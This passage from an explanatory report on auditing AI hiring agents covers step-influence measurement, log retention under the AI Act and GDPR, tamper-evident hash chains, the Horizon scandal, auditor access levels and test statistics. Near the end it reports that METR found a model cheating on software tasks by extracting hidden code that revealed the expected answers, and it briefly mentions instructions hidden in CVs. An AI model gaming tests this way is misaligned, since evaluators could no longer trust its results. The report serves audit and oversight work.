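To measure a step's influence, the investigator returns to that step, has the system choose again, lets the later steps run, and repeats this many times. The influence is the difference between the average new outcome and the original one. Because agents make their choices partly at random, the investigator also has to decide whether the later steps should use new random numbers or reuse those from the original run.

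| Step the investigator repeats | Change in outcome if later steps choose afresh | Change if later steps reuse the original random numbers |
|---|---|---|
| First idle step | −0.50 | 0 |
| Retrieval | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| Second idle step | −0.05 | 0 |
| Tool call | −0.05 | −0.05 |

If the later steps choose again, the first idle step looks exactly as influential as the retrieval, because repeating the idle step makes the retrieval choose again too. The retrieval then returns 1 only half the time, so it lowers the average outcome from 1 to 0.5, just as it would if the investigator repeated the retrieval itself. Mahale proves that the two steps' measured effects are equal on every run of this chain, so neither more repetitions nor a stricter threshold can tell them apart.

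Reusing the random numbers solves this. When the investigator repeats the idle step, the retrieval draws the same random number and returns 1 again, so the outcome doesn't change.

But a step with a measured effect of zero may still have had an influence. In about one run in ten, the tool call reverses the retrieval, returning 0 if the retrieval returns 1 and 1 if it returns 0. The average is 0.5 either way, because the retrieval's direct influence and its influence through the tool call cancel out. Mahale ran the method on 300 simulated runs. The tool call reversed the retrieval in 18 of them, and the measured effect was zero in all 18. In a real system, the two influences would be equally strong only by coincidence, so partial cancellation is more likely. For instance, a search result might support an application but also cause a later check to flag it.

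The method also gives a false zero for a step that always makes the same choice. The hiring tool rejects everyone who scores below 60, and repeating this comparison a thousand times gives the same answer each time, so the cut-off would appear to have no effect. To measure its effect, the investigator has to change the cut-off to another value, such as 55.

People may also mean different things by "the cause". Mahale compared the method with Jaineet Shah's rule, which looks for the last step that still affects the outcome. In 60 simulated runs, Shah's rule always picked the tool call, while Mahale's method found the largest effect at the retrieval step in 52. Both answers are defensible, because the outcome became settled at the tool call but the retrieval step's own choice made the difference. An auditor who reports a cause should say which of these they measured.

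To make the measurement possible at all, the system has to record:

- the order of the steps, and which earlier output each one used
- each step's input and output, and what any outside source contained at that moment
- the exact rule that turned the steps into an outcome
- a key from which the system can regenerate each random number
- the versions of the model, the software and the hardware
- which tools an investigator may safely run again, since repeating a search is harmless but sending a second rejection is not.

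The key must depend only on the run, the step and the repetition number. If it depended on the text or on the order of the calls, a repeated run would draw different numbers, and the idle step would again look as influential as the retrieval. According to Mahale, a developer can build this in with no extra work when designing the system, but nobody can add it later.

Even these records may not be enough to repeat a run. Mahale cites an experiment by Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, which sent a model the same prompt 1,000 times with random choice switched off and received 80 different answers. The server grouped its calculations differently depending on its load, which slightly changed how results were rounded. After the company changed the software to prevent this, all 1,000 answers were identical. The hiring tool's vendor rents its model and can't make that change itself, so it probably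 can't trace a rejection to a single step unless the supplier offers a reproducible service.

Mahale hasn't tried the method on a real agent, and no provider has tried to keep the full set of records. For most complaints, a simpler test would be enough, in which one detail in the CV is changed, such as a gap in employment, and the scores are compared. This would not show which step was responsible, but the applicant mostly needs to know whether the gap counted against her.

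She may already be able to ask for an explanation. Since 2 August 2026, Article 86 of the AI Act has given people a right to one from a deployer that bases a decision on the output of an Annex III system, if they consider themselves harmed by the decision. The deployer must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. But because of the postponement, the duty to log begins only on 2 December 2027. Mahale observes that for 16 months people have a right to explanations, but the act requires nobody to keep the records that could support them. An employer might dispute that the right already applies, since the postponement also covers the section on which systems count as high-risk.

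The right doesn't cover how the system produced its output, so the employer wouldn't have to identify any step in that process. It might have to say that the tool gave the CV 58 points, that the cut-off was 60, and that a recruiter confirmed the rejection without changing the score. An employer that wants to be able to report these facts in 2027 should already be recording them.

### How much to keep, and for how long

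The employer receives 2,000 applications a day. If the system records 40 events of 2 KB each per application, which is enough space for the time, the versions, a score and a short note, the log grows by 160 MB a day, or about 29 GB over six months. If every event includes the full prompt and answer, at 50 KB an event, the log grows by 4 GB a day, or about 730 GB over six months.

Both amounts fit on a single ordinary hard drive, so an employer of this size can't plausibly blame storage costs for an incomplete log. ISO/IEC warns that logging can be expensive and slow a system down, which may be true for a service with millions of users. Much of the 730 GB is repetition, because the same CV and instructions appear in many prompts. The system could store each text once and put only a short fingerprint of it, called a hash, in each event. If the distinct texts for one application came to 200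 KB, six months of complete records would take about 100 GB.

Privacy limits what can be logged more than disk space does. Six months of logs cover about 366,000 applications, and full prompts contain people's addresses, careers and sometimes illnesses. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets an organisation process only the personal data it needs, and keep them in identifiable form only as long as its purpose requires. This sets a maximum retention period for those data, but the GDPR doesn't give it as a number of months, as the AI Act does for its minimum.

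Mahale proposes keeping logs for as long as the technical documentation, which would mean ten years, and acknowledges but does not analyse the question this raises under the GDPR. The hiring system would accumulate the details of 7.3 million applications. It is hard to see why an employer would need to know in 2038 what someone wrote in a failed application for a driving job in 2028. Ten years is more reasonable for records that identify nobody, such as the dates when the model and the cut-off changed.

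But removing personal data too early makes some audits impossible. An auditor can't compare the pass rates of men and women without knowing each applicant's sex, and can't rerun a CV that the employer has deleted. Deleting only the names doesn't fully protect applicants' privacy, since a list of former employers and dates often identifies a person. The employer can replace each name in the log with a code and restrict access to the list that connects codes to people. The auditor can then calculate pass rates without seeing applicants' names, though the data still count as personal while the list exists.

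The employer doesn't have to keep everything for the same length of time. Solozobov describes three levels of detail for decision records: a few required fields, a sampled version with abbreviated context, and a full record. A plan for the hiring system could use a similar idea:

| Record | Which applications | How long |
|---|---|---|
| Score, versions, cut-off, recruiter's decision and outcome, under a code | All | 14 months, to cover a yearly audit |
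| Sex and other protected characteristics, stored separately under the same code | Everyone who provided them | 14 months |
| CV | All | Until the deadline for a discrimination claim has passed, and at least six months |
| Full prompts and answers | A random 5 per cent, and every application that leads to a complaint while the texts still exist | Six months, or until the complaint is closed |

The sample is large enough to find recurring faults. If the tool misreads one application in 1,000, it will misread about 366 in six months, and the sample should contain about 18 of them. The sample is much less useful to an individual applicant, because the full prompts for her application will most likely be gone. The auditor could reconstruct them fairly well from her CV and the recorded versions if the vendor has kept the old instructions. The system also has to pick the sample by a random rule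 fixed in advance, or the vendor could keep the prompts that make its tool look good.

Logs contain data about employees too. A record of every approval, with the recruiter's name and the time, lets an auditor see whether anyone really reviewed the rejections, but a manager could also use it to rank recruiters by speed. This might encourage the hasty approvals the auditor is looking for. The employer could use codes for recruiters as well, and let only the auditor and the person responsible for oversight look up the names.

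When an applicant complains, the employer should stop deleting her records the same day and tell the vendor to do the same, because the vendor may otherwise delete its copies on a different schedule.

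## Making logs reliable as evidence

The employer's log may contain every field that an auditor needs and still be unreliable, because the employer keeps it. Someone could change an entry after a complaint, the agent could send an email without logging it, or an entry could credit a recruiter with an approval that nobody gave. A reliable log therefore needs three properties:

- integrity: nobody has altered an entry since the system wrote it
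- completeness: every event that the log should cover has an entry
- truth: each entry matches what happened.

Good tools exist for protecting the integrity of logs, but agent developers seldom use them. *Auditable Agents* (2026) grades logs from 0, where anyone can change an entry unnoticed, to 3, where signatures let an outsider verify the entries. Only two of the approaches it surveyed had any tamper-evident or cryptographic protection. Even a log with the top grade may be missing entries or contain false ones.

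### Hash chains and checkpoints

The same data always give the same hash, or fingerprint, and with a good hash function nobody can in practice find other data that give it too. In a hash chain, each hash depends on the new entry and on the hash before it:

*hᵢ* = H(*hᵢ₋₁* joined to *eᵢ*)

Here *eᵢ* is entry number *i* in the log, *hᵢ* is its hash, and H is the hash function. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, which are impractical to compute by hand, so this example uses a toy function that multiplies the previous hash by 3, adds the score in the new entry, and keeps the last two digits. The chain below starts from 10.

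Suppose Anna, Ben and Carla apply on the same day, and the cut-off score is 60. Ben scores 64 but is rejected anyway. When he complains, an employee changes his logged score to 54 to make the rejection look correct.

| Entry | Original score | Original hash | Score after the edit | Hash that fits the edited log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Anna | 58 | 88 | 58 | 88 |
| 2. Ben | 64 | 28 | 54 | 18 |
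| 3. Carla | 41 | 25 | 41 | 95 |

If the employee changes only the score, the log still contains 28 as the hash of Ben's entry. An auditor who recalculates the hash gets 3 × 88 + 54 = 318, which gives 18, so the entry must have changed. If the employee also replaces 28 with 18, Carla's hash no longer matches. But someone who controls the whole log can recalculate every hash from Ben's onwards, and the rebuilt chain is as consistent as the original. In *Right to History*, Zhang (2026) presents a recorder for agents on personal computers and concedes that anyone with full control of the computer can rebuild its log.

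The usual remedy is a checkpoint, a copy of the latest hash that another party keeps. If the system had sent 25 to the auditor that evening, the auditor could detect the edit because the altered chain ends in 95. The auditor could also detect the deletion of Carla's entry. That deletion can't be detected from the chain alone, because without her entry the chain ends at 28 and every remaining link is correct.

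Neither the chain nor the checkpoint reveals an event that was never logged. If the agent also rejects Dan and writes no entry, the log still has three entries, ends at 25 and matches the checkpoint.

Logs can lose entries without any dishonesty. Shaw (2026), in *No Decision Without a Record*, tested a system that decides whether an agent may take each action and adds the decision to a hash chain before answering. In one test, Shaw set the database to confirm each entry slightly before saving it, then crashed the database. Over five runs, seven decisions that clients had already received vanished from the log, yet all five chains passed verification. Shaw could detect the loss only because the clients had kept their own record of the answers. When the database confirmed entries only after saving them, Shaw injected 13 kinds of fault, and none of the 125,112 decisions that clients received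 was missing from the log.

Some designs number the log entries so that a lost one leaves a gap. *HANSARD* (2026) proposes separate witnesses at the points an agent has to pass, such as model calls and tool calls, and each witness numbers the entries it records. If entry 412 follows entry 410, the auditor knows that entry 411 is missing. But an action that doesn't pass a witness never gets a number, so its absence leaves no gap.

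### What a second record adds

An agent's log usually comes from its harness, the software that calls tools on the model's behalf. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, tested whether a harness's own hash chain would expose false records. They made a harness for coding agents omit the model's reply in 14 runs and invent a sentence in 14 others. The chain passed verification in all 28 runs because the harness had correctly hashed the false entries. A ledger that the researchers kept outside the harness exposed the false records in all 28.

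Such gaps also occur by accident. In 19 of 28 runs with one model, an unmodified version of SWE-agent, a widely used harness, saved records that omitted some of the model's tool calls. The harness had rejected replies that didn't fit its format, and recorded neither the replies nor the rejections. None of the 16 agent frameworks that Dai and colleagues examined keeps a record that an outsider can check without trusting the framework.

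Even a careful reader may miss a false log. Dai and colleagues made one change to each of 115 records and showed them to people and to AI models. By majority vote, the people flagged 37 per cent of the altered records and 10 per cent of the genuine ones. One model caught 85 per cent of the alterations but also flagged 42 per cent of the genuine records. Better models may be more accurate, but no reader can find an omission that leaves no trace in the text.

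Comparing a log with the outside ledger worked much better. Messages found only in the ledger suggest omissions from the log, and messages found only in the log suggest inventions. On 84 runs for which the researchers had fixed every rule in advance, the comparison found 64 of 66 alterations and wrongly flagged none of the 84 unaltered records. The tasks were short coding jobs, so the figures might not hold for an agent that deals with job applicants, but the comparison would work the same way.

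Two records can agree and both be false. In another experiment, the researchers changed a failed software test to a pass before the result reached the model or the ledger of messages to and from it, so the ledger also recorded a pass. A separate record of the programs that had run still showed the failure, and it revealed the change in all 11 runs where there was a failure to hide. To check whether a log is true, an auditor therefore needs a record made close to the event itself.

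Readers can also misunderstand what an accurate entry covers. Shaw's system logs decisions, not actions. In the fault tests, it recorded 287 decisions that never reached the client and 4,548 that arrived after the client would have stopped waiting. A client set to refuse in such cases would not have carried out those actions, so an auditor who counted each logged "allow" as an action would have counted too many.

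### Three conditions for supporting a claim

Besides defining an auditable claim, Zhao sets three conditions that the evidence has to meet before an auditor can call a claim about an agent supported:

1. An independent record covers the actions, so that an action missing from the agent's log would show up elsewhere.
2. The authorisation is bound to each action's details, such as the recipient and the attachment, and the agent does not write the record of it.
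3. The auditor tests completeness separately from integrity, because a log can pass every check of its hashes and signatures and still lack an entry.

Suppose an agent's log shows two emails, both properly approved. The agent may have sent only those two, or it may also have sent a third without approval and left it out of the log. The log, including its signatures, is identical in both cases. An auditor who has only the log must therefore answer "undecidable" when asked whether every email the agent sent was approved, since "supported" would be wrong in the second case and "contradicted" would be wrong in the first. With a mail server's record of the third email, the auditor could tell the two cases apart. The same argument applies to approvals that only the agent records.

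Zhao assumes that the independent record is accurate and the audited party may omit actions but never invents them. But Dai and colleagues showed that a harness can invent entries. The case for a second record is just as strong, but an email that appears only in the agent's log may never have been sent, so the auditor should confirm it with the mail server before reporting a breach by the company.

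The authorisation condition may be the hardest to meet today. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, reviewed 89 sources on how agents obtain permission to act. They want every consequential action to be traceable to a person, limited to what that person delegated, and open to challenge afterwards. Few documented deployments reliably meet all three requirements.

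### The email case

Zhao illustrates the method with an invented firm whose agent summarises documents and emails them. Its policy requires a person to approve each external email with an attachment before the agent sends it. The approval must include the recipient and the attachment's hash. The claim is that every such email in March 2026 met this policy.

Three systems keep records. The agent writes its own log, an authorisation server logs approvals, and a mail gateway logs every delivery. Zhao takes the claim through five states of the evidence:

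| State | What the auditor has | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The agent's settings, which include an approval step | March claim undecidable | Settings don't show what the agent sent |
| B | An email that all three records describe in the same way, approved at 10:02:11 and delivered at 10:02:15 | This email met the policy | Recipient and attachment match, and the approval came first |
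| C | An email to a press address, with a confirmation in the agent's chat window but no approval in the server's complete log | March claim contradicted | A click in the agent's own interface is not the approval that the policy requires |
| D | An email with no approval on record, from an hour for which the server's log is lost | This email undecidable | The missing approval may have been in the lost log |
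| E | A signed agent log that verifies and lists three emails, and a gateway log that lists four | Fourth email undecidable | Several people can use the agent's account, so the sender is unknown |

In state C, the press email alone is enough to contradict the claim for the whole month, but only if nobody could have approved it during the hour missing from the log in state D. Otherwise, its approval might have been in the missing log, and that email would be undecidable too.

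State E is the easiest for a company to present as good news. Its log omits the fourth email, which the auditor learns of only from the gateway. But the log is signed, hash-chained and verified, and many customers would take that as proof that it is complete.

### "A person approves every rejection email"

The employer's claim about its rejections in March 2028 is based on three similar records: the agent's log, the mail server's record of deliveries and the personnel system's record of approvals.

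The rule that each email needs an earlier approval naming the same applicant is too loose, because someone who applies for two jobs could receive two rejections when a recruiter had approved only one. A better rule would require the approval to name the applicant, the vacancy and the version of the email's text. A recruiter could still approve 50 rejections at once, as long as the approval listed all 50.

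Suppose the mail server shows 43,400 rejection emails from the agent's account in March. The auditor compares them with the other two records and finds this:

| Emails | What the records show | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| 43,310 | An earlier approval with the same applicant, vacancy and text | Met the policy |
| 60 | A click on "approve" in the agent's chat window, but nothing in the personnel system, whose log is complete since these people applied | Broke the policy |
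| 10 | No approval, but the personnel system's log is lost for an hour in which a recruiter could have given one | Undecidable |
| 20 | No approval and no entry in the agent's log, and recruiters also use the account | Undecidable |

The 60 emails contradict the claim. Even without those, the other 30 would prevent the auditor from supporting it. For April, the employer could give the agent an account that nobody else can use and back up the list of approvals. It could also set the mail server to hold any rejection that has no matching approval, which would prevent a breach instead of recording it.

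The auditor should also check the list of applications. If 62,000 people applied in March and 43,400 received rejections, the auditor needs to account for the other 18,600. An agent that never replies to an applicant has rejected that person without sending an email, so the claim could be true even if thousands of people were rejected without any review.

Whether the records are independent depends on whom the auditor doubts. The mail server and the personnel system are independent of the agent and the team that runs it, which is enough for the employer's managers. But the employer owns both systems, so a regulator who suspects the employer needs outside records, such as the log of an external email company. The regulator could also ask 100 rejected applicants to forward their emails, and compare the times with the employer's records.

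Even perfect approval records prove only that someone using the recruiter's account approved each rejection in time, not that the recruiter thought about the application. Checking the quality of the reviews requires a test with wrongly scored CVs.

### The Post Office's Horizon records

The best-known dispute over a company's own computer records concerns Horizon, the accounting system that Fujitsu supplied to the British Post Office. Horizon was not AI. It handled about six million transactions a day, but the High Court's *Technical Appendix to Judgment (No.6) "Horizon Issues"* (2019) describes its calculations as "essentially arithmetical". The case is still relevant because the people accused on the basis of Horizon's records had no comparable records of their own.

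According to the final report of the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry, the Post Office prosecuted subpostmasters, who ran its local branches, from 2000 to the autumn of 2013, using data from its Horizon IT system as proof that money was missing. The inquiry concluded that the Post Office had "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate" (Payne, 2025, *Post Office bosses 'maintained fiction' Horizon was accurate, inquiry concludes*).

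The High Court examined the records in a judgment of December 2019, published by the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2026). The judge found that bugs had caused false shortfalls many times. Fujitsu's staff could also insert, change or delete transactions without a subpostmaster's knowledge, and a Fujitsu witness confirmed that an inserted transaction would look like the subpostmaster's own. Fujitsu kept no log of this privileged access before 2009. Until July 2015, the log showed only when staff logged on and off, not what they did. Staff used one powerful type of access 2,175 times between 2009 and 2019, and nobody could say exactly what for.

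Horizon did have a better record, a store of audit data that included each keystroke in a branch. The Post Office relied on management reports to decide how to handle a discrepancy, without first consulting the full audit data. Fujitsu charged for requests for that data above a yearly allowance. In October 2012, the reports indicated that the subpostmaster at Lepton had reversed a customer's £76.09 bill payment. He paid the money but denied reversing the payment and hired a forensic accountant. The audit data then showed that he had not reversed it.

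The judge described the audit data as complete and accurate, which now looks too generous. The same judgment mentions gaps and duplicates in the audit store. The Independent reports a warning that a tool for Horizon's online version supplied duplicate records as evidence, and that nobody could tell them apart. In March 2008, a subpostmaster at the Apex Corner branch noticed missing transactions. According to another report in The Independent, the audit data did not show that they had been missing, because Fujitsu's staff had remotely reinserted them a month later. A witness told the inquiry that the inaccurate data would very probably not have come to light if the subpostmaster had not produced a giro cheque report, which came from outside the audit store.

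If each branch had kept a copy of its transactions that Fujitsu could not write to, a transaction inserted by Fujitsu would have appeared in the central system but not in the branch's copy, and the subpostmaster could have shown the difference to a court. In reality, subpostmasters could see their transaction logs for only 42 days, and later for 60. A branch copy would not have caught every fault. If a terminal had recorded an £80 payment as £800, both copies would have contained the mistake, and correcting it would have required the customer's or the bank's record.

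When a second record differs from the first, someone has to find out why before deciding which is right. The Post Office compared Horizon with the records of its clients, such as banks, and sent branches more than 100,000 corrections a year, but it was too ready to blame the subpostmaster when the records differed. By its own figures, 23 per cent of the disputed corrections involving the bank Santander were wrong.

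### What reliable records cost

A second record may give another party personal data. If an outside company logs every rejection, it learns who applied for a job and failed. Zhao recommends limiting access and retention, and recording only the fields that the decision rule needs. For the rejection claim, these are the vacancy, the time, the hash of the text and a code for the applicant, so the record does not need the CV or the score. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) describes a tamper-evident recorder that expressly does not aim for completeness. It encrypts the contents of entries and lets the operator disclose them one at a time.

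A checkpoint is much better for privacy, because the auditor receives one hash a day and no applicant data. But deletion is awkward, because removing an applicant's entry breaks the hash chain. The employer can avoid this by storing personal data separately and putting only a hash of it in the log. It should add a random number to the data before hashing, because otherwise someone could guess a name and check whether its hash matched.

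Keeping reliable records also slows a system down. In Shaw's system, writing the entry took about 45 per cent of the server's time for each decision, and one customer organisation could make about 58 decisions a second before delays became long. Shaw measured this on a single laptop, so other machines will differ. The hiring system logs perhaps 80,000 events a day, which would take about 23 minutes to process at that rate. Speed therefore doesn't justify less reliable records for this employer, though it could be a real problem for a service with millions of users.

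When the system can't write a record, it can either refuse to act or act and leave a marker that the action went unchecked. Shaw's system offers both options and defaults to acting with a marker. A system that sends rejection emails should refuse, since an applicant loses little if the email arrives an hour late. An agent that raises alarms on a hospital ward should probably act, because failing to raise an alarm is more harmful than losing a record.

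Zhang points out that people who run agents on their own computers have no provider that keeps a separate log. A small employer may have one administrator who controls the agent, the mail server and the list of approvals. The employer can still get a checkpoint cheaply by sending the log's latest hash to its accountant or a public timestamping service, but this does not prove that the log is complete.

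Most small companies rent their email from a large provider, so the employer may already have an independent record without realising it. The supplier of the language model may also keep a copy of each request and answer. Dai and colleagues retrieved the supplier's copies of all 708 model calls in one set of runs, and every copy matched their own ledger exactly. These copies would show what the tool sent to the model about an applicant, but not whether a recruiter approved the rejection.

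A regulator could reasonably require an independent record only for actions that seriously affect people, such as rejections, and accept the agent's own log for the rest. An employer that can't get an independent record should not claim that a person approves every rejection. It could say that its system is set to require approval, which an auditor can check in the settings.

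## Giving auditors access and choosing tests

Reliable records are useful only to an auditor who is allowed to read them. The employer might keep a perfect list of its rejections, but a university researcher can't see it and can only send in applications and wait for replies. An auditor's access limits which claims she can settle and affects which tests she should run and how large they need to be.

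### What each level of access can settle

Researchers usually call an auditor's access "black-box" when she sees only a system's outputs, "white-box" when she can inspect its inner workings, and "grey-box" when it is somewhere in between. For the hiring system, it helps to distinguish four levels of access, the third of which includes the model's weights, the numbers set during training.

| What the auditor can use | A claim this can settle | A claim it leaves open |
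|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Changing the first name did not change the scores of these 500 CVs | A recruiter approved every rejection in March |
| Logs and documents | A recruiter approved every rejection in March | The language model never saw the test CVs in training |
| Weights and internals, including training data, prompts and code | The language model never saw the test CVs in training | Recruiters read each CV before they approve a rejection |
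| Staff and premises | Recruiters read each CV on the days she watched | What recruiters do when nobody is watching |

An auditor with the model's weights but no logs would know nothing about the March rejections, so more technical access doesn't always help. She should start from the claim she is checking and ask for the evidence that would settle it.

In practice, an auditor's access depends mostly on who she is. According to Vadlamani and colleagues, a company's own teams typically have white-box access, trusted outside auditors have grey-box access, and regulators have one or the other. Independent researchers, civil society groups and users typically see only outputs.

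The vendor of the hiring tool can show an auditor its own prompts and code, but it rents the language model and doesn't have the weights. This is a problem if somebody wants to repeat a test after the supplier has retired the model. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, has said that reproducing a test may require the weights, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

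Staff can explain things that no file contains. When METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates the most capable AI models, reviewed a 2025 pilot risk report by Anthropic, it used non-public evidence from existing internal documents, written answers to its questions, and interviews with key employees. An interview is often the quickest way to learn that a record exists, or why someone chose a cut-off of 60. But an auditor who hears from the product manager that the vendor tested three cut-offs still has to ask to see the test.

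### The argument over output-only audits

In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Stephen Casper and colleagues argued that an auditor who sees only outputs has to guess which inputs will make a system fail. With access to the weights, she can calculate which changes to an input would push the model towards a bad answer. She can also study the model's internal activity, or train it a little further to see whether it has abilities that ordinary questions don't reveal. Casper and colleagues also wanted auditors to see training data, documentation and the results of internal tests. They thought companies could allow all this securely without handing over the weights.

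Evidence from 2026 especially supports the part of the argument about documents. In its public risk report of August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and called a figure above two plausible. METR read the private version and calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but called it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. An outsider could not have discovered the difference between the two versions by questioning the models.

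METR had also reviewed the same section of Anthropic's February report. In May, METR (2026) published the original review and an updated version, and expected Anthropic to revise the public report roughly as the updated version anticipated.

Output-only audits have the advantage of needing nobody's permission. ProPublica's journalists judged COMPAS from its scores and what later happened to the defendants, without seeing how the program worked. Its developer disputed their choice of fairness measure but could not stop them from publishing. Ahmed and colleagues likewise needed only the models' answers to test model specs. Vadlamani and colleagues expect this kind of audit to become more desirable as companies disclose less, and add that researchers and users often see behaviour that does not appear in controlled tests.

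Vadlamani and colleagues mention the Volkswagen emissions scandal as a case of a manipulated test. The cars' software detected the laboratory test and reduced emissions during it. Researchers uncovered the discrepancy without needing the software, by measuring exhaust on the road.

A researcher could similarly send the employer 200 pairs of invented applications that differ only in the first name, and count the replies. This tests the prompt, the filters, the agent and the recruiter together, whereas an auditor with the model's weights might test only the model. It also takes up recruiters' time and may break the employer's terms of use, so she should keep the number of applications small.

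Outputs alone can often show that a system has a fault, but rarely that it has none. If the researcher finds that women's names lower the chance of an interview, the employer can't rebut this by pointing out that she never saw the code. If she finds nothing, the system may still mishandle a type of CV that she didn't think to test. It therefore makes sense to let outsiders test freely, and to require deeper access before anyone certifies that a system complies.

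### Assurance levels

A reader of an audit report needs to know how much the auditor had to take on trust. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to communicate this. It addresses developers of the most capable AI, meaning models and systems no more than a year behind the best. It defines an audit of such a company as a rigorous outside check of its safety and security claims, systems and practices, based on deep and secure access to non-public information.

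At the lower levels, the auditor relies more on what the company provides and can mostly draw conclusions about only one system. AAL-1 corresponded to the best existing practice in January 2026, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as the starting point for all frontier AI. They recommend AAL-2, which requires more non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements, and a broader assessment of risks across the company, as a near-term goal for the leading developers. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible. An auditor at AAL-4 could rule out that the company had deceived her about anything significant.

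Similarly, an auditor of the hiring system has more reason to trust a delivery log they collect directly from an outside email company than the employer's own spreadsheet.

The level describes how strong the evidence is, not how safe the company is. A developer could pass at AAL-1 and fail at AAL-2 because the second auditor saw more. Companies will probably be tempted to advertise the level itself, so a report should put the level and the verdict in the same sentence.

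Brundage and colleagues suggest several ways to protect secrets during an audit. A few members of the audit team could read the most sensitive files on the company's premises, under a strict confidentiality agreement. An AI system could also summarise material that the company can't share directly, though the auditor would then have to check the summariser too. Several of the paper's many contributors work for organisations that assess AI companies, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. These organisations would gain work if the proposal succeeded, which is a reason to scrutinise the recommendation that companies buy more audits, but it hardly affects the description of the levels.

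### How many tests are enough

Suppose the vendor claims that its tool leaves fewer than one CV in 10,000 unread. An auditor submits 500 CVs, and the tool reads them all. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of *n* clean trials in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. By the usual convention, she can rule out any rate that would have made her clean result less than 5 per cent likely. The highest rate she can't rule out is the one for which

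(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 500 clean trials, the failure rate could still be as high as 3/500, or 0.6 per cent. The employer receives 2,000 applications a day, so the tool could be leaving 12 people a day unread.

To rule out a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, the auditor needs about 30,000 trials with no failures. If one trial fails, the upper limit on the rate rises to about 4.7/*n*, where *n* is the number of trials, so she needs roughly 47,000 trials in total with no second failure.

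A computer can check whether the tool read a CV, so checking 30,000 trials would take little effort. If a recruiter had to judge each result at five minutes per CV, it would take 2,500 hours, which is more than a year of full-time work. For rare and serious failures, it is often better to build a barrier and test that. For example, a mail server that holds every unapproved rejection needs far fewer tests than an agent that usually asks for approval.

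The rule of three also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. Running 3,000 CVs ten times each doesn't amount to 30,000 independent trials, because if the tool handles a CV correctly once, it will probably do so again. The rule doesn't cover attacks either. An applicant who hides instructions in a CV is looking for wording that works, so a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 among ordinary applicants doesn't show that the tool can resist such attempts.

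Comparing two groups takes more data than people tend to expect. In the vendor's test of 400 stored applications, the tool shortlisted 30 per cent of 200 men and 22.5 per cent of 200 women, a ratio that fails the four-fifths rule. To see whether chance could explain the gap, the auditor divides it by its standard error:

*z* = (0.30 − 0.225) / √(0.2625 × 0.7375 × (1/200 + 1/200)) ≈ 1.7

Here 0.2625 is the share of all 400 applicants that the tool shortlisted, and 0.7375 is the share it did not. Auditors conventionally treat a gap as more than chance only if *z* reaches 1.96, so this result is inconclusive. The data are consistent with women's shortlisting rate being anywhere from one percentage point above men's to 16 points below it.

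The vendor might describe this as "no significant difference", which would be true but misleading. With 200 people per group, the test would miss a real gap of 7.5 points about 60 per cent of the time. The auditor needs about 540 people per group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. A company that wants a clean result therefore has a reason to keep its tests small, so the decision rule should fix the sample size in advance and call for more data if the result is inconclusive.

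Access to the logs largely solves this problem. The employer received 62,000 applications in March, and if half came from women, the same gap would give a *z* of about 21. But with so many applicants, even a gap between 30 and 29 per cent would be statistically significant, so the auditor also needs a rule about how large a gap matters.

An auditor who has only outputs can learn more from a small sample by testing pairs. Suppose she submits 200 CVs twice, once with a man's name and once with a woman's, and the outcome changes for 12 of them. Eleven pass only with the man's name, and one passes only with the woman's. If the name made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur less than 1 per cent of the time. The pass rates differ by only five percentage points, which would be too small a difference to distinguish from chance with two separate groups of 200. Pairs work better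 because only the name changes. For the same reason, they can't reveal whether a tool marks down gaps in employment, since both CVs in a pair have the same gap.

Auditors can also run too many tests. An auditor who tests 20 independent metrics, each with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm, has a

1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 64 per cent

chance of at least one false alarm even if the tool has no fault at all. Metrics for the same applicants usually overlap, so the real figure would be somewhat lower. One remedy is to divide the 5 per cent by 20 and require each metric to pass a stricter test at 0.25 per cent. That brings the overall risk back to about 5 per cent, but the auditor would then need about 1,030 people per group, instead of 540, to detect the gap between men and women. A cheaper remedy is to name one or two main metrics before the test and treat any alarm from the others as a lead to check on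 new data.

A company can exploit the same arithmetic by running 20 tests and publishing only the best result. An auditor should ask how many tests the company ran, and she may be able to count them in its test logs. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to define the metrics themselves instead of confirming a company's choices, and to prevent companies from gaming their criteria. For the hiring tool, the auditor could publish the metric and the threshold but keep the test CVs secret until the vendor has frozen the version.

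### Why test results may not carry over to use

A system can pass an honest test of adequate size and still do badly in use, because the test cases differ from the real ones. Suppose the hiring tool misreads 1 per cent of German CVs and 20 per cent of English ones. If 2 per cent of the CVs in the test are in English and the rest are in German, the tool misreads 1.4 per cent of the test CVs. If 30 per cent of real applicants write in English, it misreads 6.7 per cent of real CVs. The auditor can correct for this by weighting each language's error rate by its share of the CVs in the log, but only if the test contained enough English CVs to measure the error rate for English.

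An average over all uses can hide similar problems. Vadlamani and colleagues point out that teachers planning lessons and developers writing software use the same models very differently, so one overall figure may describe neither group. People also adapt to a system. Once applicants learn which phrases the tool rewards, their applications no longer resemble the ones stored last year.

Models that act over long periods create further difficulties. In June 2026 METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, on software tasks. The aim was to find its time horizon, roughly the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that the model completes half the time. The model cheated more often than any public model that METR had tested with the same standard setup. In one task it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The result depended almost entirely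 on how METR counted the cheating:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent range |
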